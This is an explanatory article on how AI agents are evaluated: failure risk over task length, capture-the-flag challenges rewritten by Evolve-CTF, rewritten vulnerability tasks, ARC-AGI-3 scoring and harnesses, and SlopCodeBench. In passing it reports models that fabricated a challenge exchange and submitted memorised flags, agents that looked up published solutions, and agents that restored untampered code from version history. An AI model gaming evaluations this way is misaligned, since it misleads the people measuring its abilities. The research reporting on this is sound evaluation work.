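A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same figures without any such change in risk. Suppose that, whatever the length of a task, there is a two-thirds chance that it is of a kind on which the agent has a half-life of 12 hours, and a one-third chance that it is of a kind on which the half-life is only 24 minutes. The overall success rate is

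S(t) = ⅔ × 2^(−t/720) + ⅓ × 2^(−t/24)

with t in minutes. It reaches 80% at about 27 minutes and 50% at about 5 hours, close to what METR measured for Opus 4.5. Most failures on short tasks come from the hard kind. At several hours, the agent fails almost all of the hard tasks anyway, so further length only affects its results on the easy ones, where the success rate declines slowly. The risk seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within every task.

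Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that many combinations of task difficulty and risk over time could have produced any curve of this type, however precisely METR measures it. In some of these combinations, the risk rises during a task. Similarly, three agents with the same average score can have very different chances of passing an unchanged task again.

Repeated runs can also test whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, an agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task twice as a two-hour task once, since both involve two hours of exposure to the same risk. The task length at which an agent passes all of four runs half the time should therefore be four times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average, so repeated runs of the same task gave the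 same result more often than constant risk would predict. A falling risk would have made it more than four times shorter, so this also counts against Ord's later explanation.

Zhao's analysis of the original METR data suggested that the risk of failure rises during a task for all five leading models. In the revised data, nine of ten leading models showed the same pattern in the main analysis, but none showed it clearly when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured. The calculation also assumes that runs of the same task do not fail together for an outside reason, such as a server fault.

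Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Agents may become more error-prone as they work, as the models in the running-total test did. Or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent, regardless of how long the agent has been working. Zhao concludes that METR's data cannot distinguish these explanations, because each task appears at only one length. Distinguishing them would require repeated runs of the same task at several lengths.

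## Security challenges rewritten without changing the solution

Security researchers have built variants of *capture-the-flag challenges* by changing only the program the agent has to read, leaving the goal and the solution the same. In these challenges, the player receives a program or system with a deliberate weakness and has to recover a secret piece of text, the flag. Evaluators like them because a submitted flag is either right or wrong.

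An agent can capture a flag without having the skill the challenge tests. Many challenges come from past competitions whose players published their solutions, so a model may have seen a solution, or the flag itself, during training. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated security testing, describes models that invented the whole exchange with the challenge, including the computer's replies, and then gave a memorized flag.

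An agent with web access can also look the answer up. In experiments for *CTFusion* (2026), a test built on live competitions, web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from published solutions. Agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a fixed public collection but only 6.3% of the live ones, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). The live challenges may also have been harder, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

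Even on an unfamiliar challenge, an agent may rely on names and comments instead of working out what the program does. In one public challenge, the solution is to make the program call a function named `print_flag`, a name that almost gives the answer away.

### Families of equivalent programs

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Gorzynski and colleagues, February 2026) presents Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites a challenge's Python code without changing what the code does. Most of the researchers work at Imperial College London, and one also works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

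One of the challenges, Dynastic, consists of an encrypted message and the short program that encrypted it. The program shifts each letter forward in the alphabet by its position in the message, so the solver has to shift each letter back by its position. Renaming the functions or adding code that has no effect doesn't change this solution.

The tool can replace the names of variables, functions and classes with random ones. It can also insert loops, conditional statements, functions or comments that have no effect. A much simpler example than the tool's real output shows the principle. This function adds up a list of prices:

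```python
def total(prices):
    result = 0
    for price in prices:
        result += price
    return result
```

The rewritten function does the same under other names, with a false comment and an idle loop:

```python
def map_header(queue):
    # Checks the login token
    buffer = 0
    while len("abc") > 5:
        buffer = buffer * 7
    for item in queue:
        buffer += item
    return buffer
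```

For prices of 3, 4 and 5, both return 12. The first loop never runs because "abc" has only three letters, but a reader has to notice that before ignoring the loop. Evolve-CTF uses long expressions for such conditions and nests loops. Some of the code that has no effect also reuses names from the original program, which makes it look relevant.

Another option inserts all four kinds of material but less of each, so the program is about as long as it would be with only one kind. Finally, the tool can pass the program through PyObfuscator, separate software that renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the code.

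Each version of a challenge has no insertion, one of the four kinds, or their combination. Renaming can come before this step and obfuscation after it, which gives 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions per family, including the original. Honarvar and colleagues arrange them in a tree where each version differs from its parent by one change, so an evaluator can follow a branch to see where agents begin to fail.

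The tool then runs the challenge's reference solution, which recovers the flag, on each new version to confirm that the version is still solvable. This check guards against the fault in the River Crossing test, where models lost marks on impossible puzzles. It does not show that a new version is as easy as the original, because the reference solution already contains the method and so does not test how hard that method is to find in the rewritten code.

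### Success rates under single and combined changes

The researchers used only challenges that models could solve, since they would learn little from making an unsolved challenge harder. They first tried four earlier models on 38 challenges from two public collections, Cybench and Intercode. These models reliably solved 21 and almost never solved the other 17. The researchers dropped five of the 21 because the tool could not process their code or their reference solutions had problems, which left 16.

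They then tested nine models released between June and December 2025. Four of these were also tested in a second setting with more reasoning, making 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, with up to three flag submissions and 200,000 tokens per run. Each percentage in the table is an average over 1,040 of the 24,960 total runs.

| Change to the program | Original names | Names replaced |
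|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| Conditionals inserted | 95.1% | 91.0% |
| Functions inserted | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Loops inserted | 88.5% | 81.2% |
| All four inserted | 64.0% | 55.7% |
| PyObfuscator only | 28.4% | 27.1% |

Chance explains little of the fall, since rerunning the original challenges unchanged would lose at most about 2% of the passes. The averages understate the effect on challenges that require reading the code. Three of the 16 challenges only require running a supplied program, which works just as well after obfuscation, and agents nearly always solved them. If agents solved these three every time, their success rate on the other 13 was about 56% with all four insertions and 12% with the obfuscator alone.

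The high scores under single changes count against the idea that agents were matching surface features. An agent that relied on a name such as `print_flag` should have failed once the name disappeared, but renaming lowered the success rate by less than a percentage point, and misleading comments made just as little difference.

These scores do not rule out that the agents remembered the challenges. The rewrites leave the flag unchanged, so an agent that remembered the flag or the published method could still use it. The agents failed most of the obfuscated versions, which is some evidence that they did not remember the flags, because an agent that knew the flag could have submitted it without reading the program. An evaluator could test for remembered flags more directly by giving each version a new flag.

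Combining the four kinds of insertion lowered the success rate more than their separate effects would suggest. If each kind had cut the rate by the same proportion as it did alone, the rate with all four would have been about 82%. It was 64.0%, even though the combined version contained less of each kind. Length does not explain the difference well, since the combined version was about as long as those with a single kind of insertion.

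Renaming also had a larger effect once the program contained idle code, lowering success by about seven points when added to the loops and eight when added to all four insertions. Perhaps meaningful names had helped agents tell the original code from the filler. The eight-point difference is less certain than the larger falls, because the 90% confidence intervals for the two combined versions overlap (58.9% to 69.2% and 50.3% to 61.1%).

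### What the agents did with the rewritten code

Across all runs, agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original challenges, 4,535 after renaming and 8,776 after the four combined insertions. The insertions raised the average from about four calls per run to about eight. Much of the increase came from commands that search a file or print selected lines, while agents printed whole files about as often as before.

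In one trajectory, DeepSeek V3.2 was given a program with random names and all four insertions that was too long to display in full. It searched for encryption-related words, read the lines around the matches, recognized the type of encryption despite the names, and captured the flag. The agent changed how it read the program but kept the same solution, so its success did not depend on the original wording of the code.

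Of the failed runs, 97.9% ended at the token limit and only 1.1% ended after three wrong flags. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the rewrites mostly made agents work harder and did not typically cause logical errors. The figures support this less strongly than they seem to, because flags usually have a recognizable format. An agent pursuing a wrong idea can often see that it has no flag yet and will keep working until it reaches the token limit.

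Two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at the same obfuscated challenge show that small mistakes could make the difference between success and failure. In one, it decompressed the program straight away and eventually found the flag. In the other, it failed to decompress the program at first because of a syntax error, and it spent many tokens trying to install software it did not need. It decompressed the program later but reached its token limit before it could finish. The researchers think it would probably have succeeded with more tokens.

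The obfuscator also adds work the original challenge did not require, such as decompressing the code and decoding its text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) reports a similar divide in models' ability to find internet addresses hidden in code. Renaming and idle code made little difference, but most models missed more than 95% of the addresses once these were encrypted, even with the key in the code. Such a failure is poor evidence of brittleness, since a sound method for reading ordinary code may not include decryption.

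The token limit may have hidden further successes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and the company Irregular gave agents far larger budgets than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which is 250 times the limit in Evolve-CTF. Those tasks were different from Evolve-CTF's and often harder, and extra tokens can just prolong a run that has already gone wrong. An evaluator could check whether a higher limit helps by running the original and rewritten challenges at several limits. If the gap in success rates closed as the limit rose, the rewrites would mainly have added work.

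More reasoning had a small and inconsistent effect. The researchers estimated how often each configuration would outperform another on the same version of a challenge, counting ties as half. With more reasoning, this score rose from 46.4% to 52.4% for GPT-5.1 and fell from 60.4% to 56.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. It barely changed for Kimi K2 and fell slightly for Qwen 3 Max. The fixed token limit may have hidden some of the benefit, because an agent that reasons longer has fewer tokens left for other work.

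### Newer models and larger programs

All the models in Evolve-CTF date from 2025. AISI has since reported success rates near 100% for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow security tests, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Newer agents might therefore do much better on the same rewritten challenges. However, agents still struggle with rewrites of larger programs.

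Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues tested agents on real C and C++ software in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (October 2026). The agents had to find a known flaw and produce an input that triggered it. The researchers rewrote the code in ways that imitated ordinary maintenance, such as moving repeated lines into a shared function. After each rewrite, they ran the software's own tests and replayed an input known to trigger the flaw, which served as a reference solution.

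GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the Codex harness, succeeded in 63.3% of runs on the original code and an average of 36.8% across 21 kinds of rewrite. The tasks were chosen from those this agent had already solved once, so without new runs on the original code, its success rate would have seemed to fall from 100%. Across six pairings of model and harness, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the average success rate fell from 32.8% to 20.4%.

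Combining changes lowered performance here too. With three of the rewrites, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 34.4% when they were applied one at a time, 26.7% in pairs, and 20.0% with all three together.

Renaming, which had hardly mattered in Evolve-CTF, cut the agent's success rate to 23.3%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect to confusing names. The programs were much larger than in Evolve-CTF, so the agent may have relied more on names to decide where to look. In another test, the agent could first rewrite the altered code to make the flaw easier to find. When it knew which change the researchers had made, it regained an average of 25.9 points for standard disguises such as renaming, but only 3.5 for the rewrites that imitated maintenance. Some of its failures on the standard disguises were therefore not due to a lack of ability, although it also had an extra budget for the rewriting.

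The token budget explains less of these results than it may in Evolve-CTF. With four times the budget, GPT-5.6 Sol still did about 20 points worse on the rewritten code than on the original. Of 109 failed trajectories from six tasks, 80% ended with an input that did not trigger the flaw, and 20% ran out of budget.

Zhu and colleagues also applied some changes in reverse. On four tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 50.0% of runs with the original code and 41.7% after the researchers moved repeated lines into shared functions. When they instead replaced calls to existing shared functions with copies of the functions' contents, it succeeded in 8.3%. If one style were harder to read, a change in the opposite direction should have helped. A loss in both directions suggests that the agent's success was brittle because it depended on the particular form of the original code. But four tasks are very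 few, and the selection favoured versions that happened to suit this agent. Code that it had failed on at first might have become easier after a rewrite.

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of bug fixing, found smaller effects. For each of 54 tasks, the researchers ran agents 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. They tested four models in two harnesses on two collections of tasks, 16 combinations in total. The average success rate fell by at most 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in six combinations. Agents also took up to 9.9% more steps and spent up to 22.9% more on tokens, sometimes with almost no change in their success rate. The effects also depended on the harness. On one collection, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the least affected models in one harness and the most affected in the other.

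Some of these rewrites added decoys, pieces of code that did nothing but contained words from the bug report. When Mahmud and colleagues added too many, agents often noticed the tampering and restored the original code from the project's version history. The agents were then solving the base task, and an evaluator who saw only the final score could have mistaken any success for robustness to the rewrite. The researchers therefore limited the number of decoys.

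## Puzzle games whose levels get harder: ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small puzzle games. The agent gets no goal or instructions, whereas in a security challenge it knows what it has to find and can read the program that hides it. It has to work out from its own moves what the game's controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels that build on the same rules, so level 2 is a harder test of a theory of the game that was good enough for level 1.

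### Rules, levels and human players

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, the agent presses one of up to five keys, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable pictures such as keys or flowers, so players cannot rely on what these usually mean. In one public game, ls20, the player moves around a map, changes a symbol along the way and brings it to a matching object.

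The first level is an easy tutorial. Later levels require the player to combine rules learned earlier, and some add new ones. The designers avoided games that have a single rule and only grow in size, like a Tower of Hanoi with more disks. The levels resemble the stages of a software task, with the useful difference that every agent starts level 2 from the same board, however it won level 1, and carries over only what it has learned and still remembers.

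To check that luck wouldn't be enough to win, ARC Prize ran up to a million random moves and required that they win no level after the first. The first levels are tutorials and are easier to win by chance. For example, random play wins the first level of ls20 about once in 355 attempts. The check doesn't catch levels that an agent can win with a consistent but wrong theory that happens to lead to the right moves.

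Ten members of the public tried each game, also without instructions. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed every level. So its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all.

Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses a semi-private set of 55 to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a competition. To show why scores on the public games should be treated with caution, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying recorded human moves. The program's success is brittle because it would fail as soon as a level changed.

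### Scoring by number of actions

An agent scores more for winning a level in fewer actions. Its reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on another system for playing these games, restates the official rule. If first-time human players who finished a level needed a median of h actions and the agent needed a, then

level score = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human median gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, ARC Prize normally stops an agent after five times the human median, when finishing the level would score only 4%.

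Later levels carry more weight, because an agent may pass the early ones by limited exploration or chance. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k,

game score = the smaller of (1 + … + k) ÷ (1 + … + n) and the weighted average of the level scores

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The table gives a worked example for an invented six-level game.

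| Level | Weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 60 | not reached | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 70 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the agent scores 3.42 ÷ 21 = 16.3%, although it completed half the levels. The cap of 6 ÷ 21 = 28.6% doesn't affect this score. An agent that wins only level 1 can score at most 1 ÷ 21 = 4.8%. This maximum is even lower in most games, since the 25 public games have 183 levels in total, about seven each, according to *Schema* (2026).

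An agent can therefore win the first level of several games and still score near zero. To study brittleness, it would be more useful to know how often an agent that won one level failed the next.

### A win with the wrong theory

In May 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models on the public games, along with their written reasoning, to look for the reasons.

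The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each game. They then had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code compare the models' reasoning with that strategy and identify where the reasoning went wrong. They combined the results for each model, then across models, and had a person check the findings.

One of the games, ka59, has two characters and two outlined targets. Opus won its first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported the active character. The level was simple enough to win by acting on that belief. Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus then theorized that it should click each target to fill it, and the run failed.

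Opus won level 1 only because its wrong theory led to the same result as the right one in that level's layout. The coin-collecting agents had the same problem, but they learned their habit over a long period of training. Opus formed its theory within a single game, and the win then seemed to confirm it.

In ar25, Opus recognized by its fourth move on level 1 that movements were mirrored, and it won the level. Level 2 adds a mirror axis that the player can move. Opus discovered this at step 227, but then began to assume rules that don't exist in the game, such as punching holes and needing a flip.

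ARC Prize puts both cases under the heading "Solved The Level, Didn't Learn The Game" and concludes that the first win in each hid a missing or distorted idea. This conclusion fits ka59 better than ar25. In ar25, Opus won level 1 for the right reason and also found the new rule in level 2, but it failed because it didn't retain that rule or use it to plan.

Opus scored higher on ka59, where its theory of the game was wrong, than on ar25 (2.04% versus 0.15%), mostly because it won the first level of ka59 in far fewer actions relative to the human players. That efficient win did not reflect an understanding of the game, as efficient wins usually do.

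The replay is better evidence about Opus's win on level 1 of ka59 than about its failure on level 2. Opus failed almost every level beyond the first, including level 2 of ar25 after a correct start, so it might have failed level 2 of ka59 even with the right theory of the click.

The analysis describes two other kinds of failure. In the most common one, a model identified what an action did but not how that helped to win. In cd82, for example, Opus had identified by step 4 that one key rotated a container and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint. But it never worked out that it should rotate the container and then dip it to reproduce the target picture.

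The other error was to mistake a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, and the models also drew on Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 tended to produce many ideas without settling on one. In ka59, it correctly identified the targets and the second character but never acted on this consistently. Opus was more likely to commit to one theory, even if it was wrong.

These categories come from reading the models' written reasoning, so they depend on how well it reflects what determined the moves. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so ARC Prize had to run it again in an "analysis mode" that asked for more explanation. The post gives no counts for the three kinds of failure. The 160 replays average about three per game for each model, but the post doesn't report whether Opus reached the same theory of the click in its other attempts at ka59.

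### OpenAI's reply about lost memory

The models also had trouble remembering what they had done, for reasons mostly unrelated to the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) traces much of the poor performance of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans behind those moves.

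The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes at least one character, the conversation can hold at most about 42 screens. By step 100, an agent would have lost the record of its first 50 or so moves unless it had kept copying what it learned into new notes.

OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarizes old parts of the conversation instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

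The most striking change was in a game where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings.

Because the model and the games stayed the same, the failures that disappeared cannot have been due to levels that were too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness caused them, as output limits may have caused some of the failures on long puzzles. But OpenAI was testing its own model, and it doesn't report a separate score for each setting, so we can't tell which one produced the 25-point gain. It also doesn't report how much the results vary between identical runs, though a gain that large is unlikely to be mostly chance.

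ARC Prize had chosen a plain harness so that the score would measure the model and not the people who prepared it for the test. Earlier, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize took this as evidence that such harnesses don't reliably carry over to new games. The tr87 result also showed, months before OpenAI's reply, that a model could score zero on a game it was able to play almost perfectly with the right harness.

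François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted OpenAI's two settings because they were not made for these games, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejected harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

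That headline compares scores from different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private ones. It is unclear which set is harder, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, whereas ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

By September, the official setup had changed too. When ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it rewrote the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Opus 4.7 therefore scored 0.18% with a less helpful prompt than later models received.

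OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was then tested in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model decide which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and uses compaction. The table gives the model's scores on the semi-private games, as reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
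|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores that most reports quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort in both columns, the gap is 35.9 points. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so small differences within a column mean little. The gap between the columns is at least 35 points in every row, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

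In the last row, reasoning was switched off, so there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve, but the Provider Adapter still raised the score by 61.5 points. Most of that gain probably came from how it handled the older parts of the conversation. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness could carry forward.

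With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because most real situations lack the games' fixed rules and clear goals.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built. The Provider Adapter is the better starting point for studying brittleness, because the agent is less likely to fail a later level just because it has lost its notes.

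Several models have since reached or come close to the maximum. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list omits the harness used, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter score, so these figures should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Other recent models score far lower, such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

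These high scores could be narrow in a different way, because developers have known the format since March and could train models on similar games. ARC Prize anticipated this risk. When Claude Opus 5 took the lead in July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compared the result with Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

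### Wrong theory or lost memory

OpenAI's experiment does not overturn the interpretation of ka59. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody has published the same comparison for Opus 4.7. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize's interface specifically disadvantaged OpenAI's models, so Opus may not have lost its reasoning in the same way. The first level of ka59 took only 37 actions, which could have fitted within the limit of about 42 screens, so lost moves are unlikely to explain the wrong theory in level 1.

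Forgetting may better explain what happened next. Opus still had its theory in level 2, so it must have either kept the theory in its notes or arrived at it again. But it may have lost the early observations that could have shown the theory was wrong. If the same limit applied in ar25, the moves from which Opus first recognized the mirror would have been lost long before step 227. Opus could lose a new discovery just as easily if it did not write it down.

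Some evidence suggests that knowing the rules makes most of the difference. The software vendor Agno reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 with notes from a stronger model that had already played the games. Agno ran the test itself and the results are unverified. The notes may also have included solutions to particular levels as well as rules.

To separate the explanations, an evaluator could let Opus 4.7 play level 1 of ka59 until it wins with the wrong theory, and save the whole conversation, including the reasoning. The evaluator should not rely on what Opus wrote to confirm that it holds this theory, and could instead ask it, in a copy of the conversation, to predict the screen after a click on a particular cell. The games are deterministic, so the prediction is either right or wrong.

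Opus would then play level 2 many times from the saved point under four conditions. The harness would either keep or discard reasoning and old moves, and Opus would either continue with its own theory or be told in one sentence what a click really does. The harness would have to repeat that sentence every turn so that it isn't discarded with the old messages. The table uses invented percentages to show the pattern of level 2 wins that each explanation predicts.

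| Cause of the failures | Memory cut, own theory | Memory cut, rule given | Memory kept, own theory | Memory kept, rule given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong theory | 10% | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Lost memory | 10% | 10% | 70% | 70% |
| Both, either being enough to fail | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Wrong theory that lasts because Opus forgets the evidence against it | 10% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Level too hard for Opus | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

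In the first and third rows, the wrong theory is enough to make Opus fail even with a good memory. In the fourth row, Opus would correct its mistake if it could see what had happened earlier. Keeping everything in memory might also entrench a bad theory. Karten's *Continual Harness* tries to reduce this risk by labelling each remembered rule with a confidence level, from untested guess to repeatedly confirmed.

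An extra sentence could help merely by drawing attention to the click, so some runs should receive a control sentence of the same length that is true but does not explain the click. The same design would work for ar25, where the extra sentence would only remind Opus of the movable axis it had already found. If the reminder were enough for Opus to win when the harness cut its memory, this would show that Opus could apply the rule but had lost track of it.

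## Programs that an agent must keep extending: SlopCodeBench

Each level in ARC-AGI-3 starts from a fixed board, but an agent that must extend its own program starts from the code it wrote earlier. The agent can therefore pass one stage with code that makes the next stage harder.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents extend their own programs, using 36 programming problems divided into 196 checkpoints, three to eight per problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it receives a new specification and the folder as the agent left it, but no record of the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code what it did before.

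The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, such as the commands it accepts and the output it prints, so the agent decides how to organize the code. They include examples, but the agent can't see the tests. The benchmark appeared in March 2026. A later revision covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and all of them write in Python.

### A code-search tool in five stages

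One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. At stage 1, the tool takes a folder and a list of rules, such as "find every `TODO:`", searches the Python files and prints the position of each match. An agent could select the files like this:

```python
if path.endswith(".py"):
    search(path, rules, "python")
```

Or it could keep the languages in a table:

```python
LANGUAGES = {".py": "python"}

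language = LANGUAGES.get(suffix)
if language:
    search(path, rules, language)
```

Both versions pass stage 1. Stage 2 adds JavaScript and C++, which together have nine file extensions. The agent with the table adds nine entries, while the agent that wrote "python" directly into its code has to find every place where the code handles only Python, such as the choice of files, the label in the output and the check on which languages a rule may name.

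Stage 3 adds searches by code structure. The pattern `print($X)` has to match both `print(total)` and `print(max(a, b))`, and the tool has to report what `$X` matched each time. Ordinary text searches handle nested brackets badly, so the tool needs to parse each language. An agent that built everything around text searches has to replace the core of its program. Stage 4 adds automatic fixes and rules that select particular kinds of code element.

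Stage 5 adds Go, Rust and Java. This resembles the request at stage 2, but each new language may now have to work with patterns, selectors and fixes as well as text searches. The agent can make most of the changes in one place if the program handles all languages there, but it has to update every feature if each has its own branches for Python, JavaScript and C++. In one solution, a function had grown to 117 lines by this stage, with branches for every kind of rule inside one loop.

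The Python-only version is reasonable at stage 1, because the specification requires nothing else and preparing for every possible extension wastes a lot of effort. From stage 2 on, however, it is clear that the list of languages can grow, and the agent can reorganize the code before adding more.

### Strict, isolated and core solve rates

Each checkpoint has core tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows, further tests of functionality, and tests of how the program handles errors. From the second checkpoint on, there are also regression tests, which repeat the tests from all earlier checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues calculate three solve rates:

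- The *strict* rate is the share of checkpoints at which the program passes every test.
- The *isolated* rate ignores the regression tests but requires the program to pass all the others.
- The *core* rate requires only the core tests.

The strict rate tends to fall during a problem because an agent that makes a mistake at one checkpoint can fail every later checkpoint until it repairs the mistake. The isolated rate removes this penalty, but its name is misleading because the agent is still working on its own earlier code. The table shows the rates for seven models, each in its best run with a basic prompt.

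| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% |

GPT-5.5 passed the core tests at 131 of the 196 checkpoints. At 76 of these, it failed at least one other test of the new stage. At another 26, it passed every new test but failed one from an earlier stage. The remaining 29 were strict passes. Of its 167 failures, 141 therefore involved the new specification.

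No model solved any of the 36 problems from start to finish. The researchers had removed problems that leading agents could solve in one go, which makes this result less surprising. Even if earlier code never caused any trouble, GPT-5.5 at its isolated rate would pass five independent times in a row only about 0.2% of the time. The researchers also judged every problem solvable in principle, which is a weaker check than running a reference solution, as Honarvar and colleagues did for the rewritten security challenges.

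The decline within problems is more informative. Between the first and last checkpoints, the core rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The core rate was 2.5 times the isolated rate at the start and 5.4 times at the end, so the isolated rate must have fallen from about 26% to less than 7%. But the pass rate for the additional functionality tests only fell from 62.7% to 57.7%. If the agents' code had become unworkable, that rate should have fallen further. Later specifications may contain more core requirements, which would lower the core rate because a program has to meet all of them to pass.

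### Structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. *Structural erosion* is the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. The measure uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of points where a function can take different paths, such as `if` statements and loops. Each function has a mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

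Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

An invented version of the search tool with three functions shows how this works.

| Function | CC | Lines of code | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_rules` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `find_matches` | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| `print_match` | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

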